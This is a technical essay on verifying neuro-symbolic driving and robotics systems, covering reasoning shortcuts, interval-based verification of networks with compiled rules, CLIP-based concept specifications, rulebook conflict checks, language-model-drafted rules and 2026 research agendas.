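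Suppose a model is trained to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and the training data never pairs an even first digit with an odd second one. The model could represent every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in the training data, but for a 4 followed by a 7 it gives −1 instead of 1.

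Learned rules allow many more solutions than fixed ones. In the driving task with two concepts, 27 solutions fit every decision when the rule is fixed. If the network can also learn any rule from the two concepts to "stop" or "go", 216 solutions fit. Eight of these are the intended solution under other names, for example with the two concepts exchanged and the rule adjusted to match. A person could rename the concepts afterwards. The other 208 give at least one situation a wrong meaning.

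Bortolotti and colleagues studied such joint shortcuts in a 2025 paper. Marconato and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that many of the usual remedies do not carry over to them. Concept labels and additional tasks helped but were not enough. With concept labels, a model could reach high concept accuracy and still learn the wrong rule, which an engineer who checked only the concepts would miss. It is unknown whether a stronger remedy exists.

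### How many labels rules can save

Written rules can replace many labels if they are strict. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the repair had to set only two of the ten outputs, and the rules determined the other eight. With the two sums, people have to label two of the four outputs. Without any rules, they would have to label three, and the fourth would be whichever number was left, since each occurs once. BDD-OIA's rules, at least as the eight examples represent them, did not reduce the number of labels needed.

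Takemura and colleagues also prove general limits. If k shortcuts remain and there are r possible meanings, people need to label at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

outputs, and at most all those on which the valid mappings disagree. For the two sums, k is 7 and r is 4, so the minimum is two. But a "label" here states what an output always stands for. A real network's output may respond to pedestrians in daylight and to red lights at night, and then no single label describes it.

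Engineers also need concept labels to test the result, because a network with a shortcut can predict the decisions as accurately as one without. Without labels, they could compare the concepts of several separately trained networks. This would reveal a problem if the networks disagreed, but they may agree only because they all learned the same shortcut.

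## Can the combined system be verified?

A car that keeps track of a pedestrian hidden from view relies on a neural network, a solver and a set of rules. A proof that the car never hits the pedestrian has to cover all three, and engineers can prove only some of what that requires.

| What has to hold | In the running example | How engineers can show it |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts are stable | A slightly different image of the woman still gives "pedestrian" | By proof, for small networks and very small changes |
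| The concepts are right | The network reports "pedestrian" when she is there | By testing on labelled images |
| The reasoning is correct | The solver derives "behind the van" exactly when the facts and rules imply it | By proof, or by checking each answer |
| The rules are right | Someone who disappears behind a van stays there unless something indicates otherwise | By proof that the rules don't conflict, and by data and expert review for the rest |
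| Together they make the car safe | The car stops in time | By proof, if everything above holds |

Suppose engineers have proved that the reasoning and the braking are correct, but the network's concepts are wrong in 0.1% of encounters and the rules lack a necessary exception in 0.01%. Every collision involves at least one of these errors, so the car collides in at most 0.1% + 0.01% = 0.11% of encounters, even if the errors tend to occur together. Perfect rules would lower this limit only to 0.1%.

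### Verifying a network and its rules together

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the final conclusion is stable instead of checking each concept separately. In its driving example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One gives probabilities for a red light and for a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions.

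A program compiles the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. For this example the circuit computes

p = brake + accelerate · (1 − red) · (1 − car)

where each word stands for a probability from the networks, and p is the probability that their outputs obey the rules. If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, p is 0.724. Verifiers can handle these operations, so the team attaches the circuit to the two networks and treats the whole as one network. The verifier then propagates intervals from the pixels to p. If the lower bound on p is above 0.5, the system counts as robust for that image.

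Interval arithmetic ignores how values are connected, as it does inside a network. Suppose small changes to the image let "brake" vary from 0.3 to 0.5, "accelerate" from 0.5 to 0.7, "red" from 0.2 to 0.6 and "car" from 0 to 0.1. Interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the proof fails. But this bound combines the lowest values for braking and accelerating, which cannot occur together because the two always add up to 1. The true minimum is at least 0.552. The upper bound is 1.06, which is impossible for a probability.

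Exact bounds take much more computation. If only one input probability changes, p changes linearly, so its minimum and maximum occur where every input probability is at one end of its range. With n input probabilities there are 2ⁿ such combinations, and finding the ones that minimize or maximize p is NP-hard even after compilation.

Manginas and colleagues measured the loss of precision on sums of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.001. Both methods in the table use intervals for the network that reads the digits. One then uses a solver for the rules of addition, while the other uses intervals for those too.

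| Digits in the sum | Proved robust, with solver | Proved robust, intervals only | Average bounds, with solver | Average bounds, intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 |

With five digits, using intervals throughout makes the average range almost a quarter wider but lowers the share of cases proved by less than two percentage points. With six digits, the solver finished less than 5% of the cases in 72 hours. The table doesn't show how much precision the intervals lose inside the digit network, because both methods lose the same amount there. Marabou, an exact verifier, took 314 seconds per image for that network alone.

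For the driving test, the team selected 3,143 frames from ROAD-R in which the recorded driving obeyed the two rules. Each frame has 230,400 input values, about an eighth as many as an image from the running example's camera. The two networks each have six layers and were right on about 97% and 96% of the test frames. The method took less than a tenth of a second per frame. It proved robustness for 96.8% of the frames when each input value could change by up to 0.00001, for 82.6% at 0.0001, for 6.2% at 0.0005, and for none at 0.001.

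If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of a camera's 255 brightness steps is about 0.004. The largest change tested is a quarter of that, so these proofs cover only changes smaller than a camera would normally record. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds and networks trained for verification will help.

The proofs also establish only that the networks' outputs are consistent with each other. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, p is close to 1 because the outputs are consistent, and the verifier may well prove that p stays close to 1.

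### A second network as the specification

To relate a network's decision to what is in the image, a specification needs a predicate such as "the image contains a stop sign". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train another network g to supply it. The property for the driving network f is then

∀x: g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

The verifier receives both networks and searches for an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f does not output a command to slow down. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to accept such queries. They recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. Regulators could also publish reference networks.

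Their experiments used a simpler property, that f assigns an image to a class whenever g recognises that class. The traffic-sign images were 16 by 16 pixels. The network under test, f, had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and g had three hidden layers of 5 each. Marabou proved the property for all ten kinds of sign. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

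The success with traffic signs is surprising because the property covers every possible input, including noise. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains it. Another possible explanation is that g rarely or never answered "yes". Only about one sign in ten belongs to any given class, so a tiny network can be right most of the time by always answering "no". The property is then true of any f. Engineers can rule this out by checking that g recognises real examples.

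A second network can also help specify which images a property should cover. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Xie and colleagues restricted a property about confidence to images that an autoencoder reconstructs well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without the restriction they were mostly noise.

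### What such a proof is worth

Suppose a verifier proves that the car brakes whenever g detects a pedestrian in its path. The car can then fail to brake for a pedestrian only if g misses her too:

P(f does not brake | pedestrian) ≤ P(g misses | pedestrian)

Engineers still have to measure g's miss rate. If g detects all the pedestrians in 3,000 independent test images, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and so is the rate at which f fails to brake under the same conditions. When the manufacturer updates f, the same limit applies to the new version once the verifier has proved the property for it, and engineers do not need to test another 3,000 images.

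Since f has to brake whenever g reports a pedestrian, it also brakes needlessly at least as often as g raises a false alarm. If both networks learned from labels that leave out most half-hidden people, both may miss the woman as she comes out from behind the van. The property still holds, and a test set labelled the same way would not reveal the problem.

A reliable g would probably have to be large, and the verifier would have to handle it together with f. The networks in these experiments were far smaller than any practical pedestrian detector.

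### Concepts from captions

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid most of that computation in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns a picture or a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. The closer the picture's vector is in direction to the sentence's, the better the sentence fits the picture. Averaging the vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", gives a direction for the concept "metallic".

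Engineers can then write properties such as "if the network answers 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears". The network under test, ResNet18, also turns each image into 512 numbers, w, and its last layer chooses one of ten classes from them. The team learned a linear conversion z = Mw + d from these numbers to CLIP's. With q₁ as the direction for wheels and q₂ as the direction for ears, both scaled to length 1, the condition is

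z·q₁ > z·q₂

This is a linear inequality, and so is each condition for the answer "truck". A solver can therefore search for a counterexample in a few seconds. The proof covers only the last layer, not the layers that process the pixels.

The team had to choose which values of w a proof should cover. They started with a box bounded by the lowest and highest values that each of the 512 numbers in w takes among images the network classifies as trucks. This box contains many combinations that no image produces, and the solver found violations in it. Smaller boxes had smaller violations. Of the 21 smallest boxes for trucks and cars, the paper names three without violations, and each contained a single point.

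Before attempting proofs, Mangal and colleagues checked on test images that the concepts behaved sensibly, and most did. But the predicate is computed from w, so it depends on the network under test. In one example, ResNet18 mistakes a plane for a ship. CLIP recognises the plane when given the picture itself, but it also classifies the plane as a ship when given the converted numbers. If a pedestrian detector's early layers failed to preserve information about the woman's shoulder, a predicate for "pedestrian" built this way would probably miss it too, and the property would still hold.

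### Checking the rules

Automated reasoners can check a set of rules for contradictions, but a set without contradictions may still be impossible to obey in some situations. Suppose engineers add a rule to the driving example that the car must accelerate when an ambulance is behind it. The rules are consistent, because a car with a clear road and no ambulance can obey all of them. At a red light with an ambulance behind, it can't. Engineers can find such conflicts by asking a solver for a situation s in which neither action obeys the rules R:

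∃s: ¬R(s, brake) ∧ ¬R(s, accelerate)

They can then rank the rules. Manas and colleagues describe a version of the rulebook in which any two rules can be compared by priority, although rules of equal rank may still conflict.

A solver can't detect a missing rule. The two original rules cover red lights and cars but not pedestrians. If the light is green and no car is in front, accelerating obeys both rules even when the woman is in the road. Engineers can look for such gaps in recordings by listing every scene in which a careful driver braked although the rules allowed accelerating. This finds a gap only if the recordings include a scene that reveals it.

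Domain experts also have to review the rules. Manas and colleagues describe a project that translates traffic law into structured English, then into Boolean logic, and shows the result in diagrams called Lawmaps. Legal experts can check whether the formal rules capture the intent of the law and whether the numbers engineers chose, such as a minimum distance, are defensible.

The review has to continue if the rules change while the system is in use. In the screw-fastening design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, repeated damage to screw threads could lead the system to propose lowering a torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres, which an expert has to approve. Any earlier guarantee against overtightening would still hold under the lower limit, but engineers would have to repeat any proof that every screw ends up tight enough.

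### Rules drafted by language models

A rule drafted by a language model may be plausible but wrong. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend treating everything a model drafts as a candidate that other tools should check. These tools should confirm that the draft is well formed, can be satisfied, traces back to a written requirement, and fits the system's observed behaviour.

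TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result against that language, and builds simulator tests from it. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including sketches of the road. In both systems, a mistake in the language model's output leads to a bad test instead of a bad driving decision.

Manas and colleagues describe another system, which they call experimental, that uses a language model while the car drives. It retrieves the traffic laws that apply, for example when a school bus has its lights flashing, and the language model interprets them for the planner. A misinterpretation could affect the car's next manoeuvre before anyone has reviewed it.

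Automatic checks can also pass a wrong rule. Suppose a model turns a traffic code into "stop for pedestrians at crossings" and leaves out a driver's duty of care elsewhere. The rule would pass because it is well formed, consistent and traceable to a real paragraph of the code. It would not have protected the woman in Tempe, who was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

Published accounts of these methods often omit the error rates needed to judge them. Zheng and colleagues say TARGET's intermediate language improves accuracy but give no figure when they describe it. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that purely neural methods of drafting test scenarios tend to invent details and are sensitive to prompt wording, but they also give no figures.

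Engineers could use a large set of drafted rules without review only if the error rate were very low. ROAD-R has 243 rules. If a model had a 99% chance of drafting each one correctly, independently of the others, there would be only a 9% chance that all 243 were right. For a 95% chance, the error rate could be no more than about one rule in 4,700.

### The 2026 agendas

Several groups published research agendas in 2026 for robots, vehicles and other systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge. The two agendas led by Xi Zheng, from June and October, and the one by Wickramarachchi and colleagues agree on much of the design. All three propose an explicit description of the scene between perception and decisions, with the uncertainty of each fact attached. They also propose tools to check decisions against written constraints, and monitors to watch the system in use. They agree partly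 because four people co-wrote both of Zheng's agendas.

The RAIL principles, by Chiatti and colleagues, are reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and the paper places AI systems on a scale for each. The assurances scale runs from networks trained without stated requirements, through networks with penalties or output layers that enforce rules, to networks whose design guarantees the requirements.

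The October agenda recommends that engineers verify the parts of a large model for which they can state a precise property and use a backup controller for the rest, rather than try to prove the whole model correct. In this arrangement, known as a Simplex architecture, a learned controller drives until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The backup could slow the car to 15 km/h. Engineers set the monitor's thresholds by testing, and Zheng and colleagues note that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

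Wickramarachchi and colleagues limit their guarantee in a similar way, to checking their planner's actions "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". In their example, the planner's query about whether a screw fits a hole returns "true", although the camera system identified the screw's thread size with a confidence of only 0.70. The design lets engineers block low-confidence facts, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

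Researchers have demonstrated some parts of these designs. The October agenda cites a proof for an emergency braking system that covers a neural controller together with a model of the vehicle's motion, but it calls scalable assurance across perception, reasoning and physical action an open research direction. The June agenda reports no experiments. Chiatti and colleagues describe balancing assurances with scalability as an open challenge, especially in complex real-world use.

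Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a large neural network with strict guarantees. The network proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Nobody has to trust the network, because Lean rejects every invalid proof. Lean can do this because mathematicians have defined exactly what a valid proof is, which nobody has done for a pedestrian in an image.
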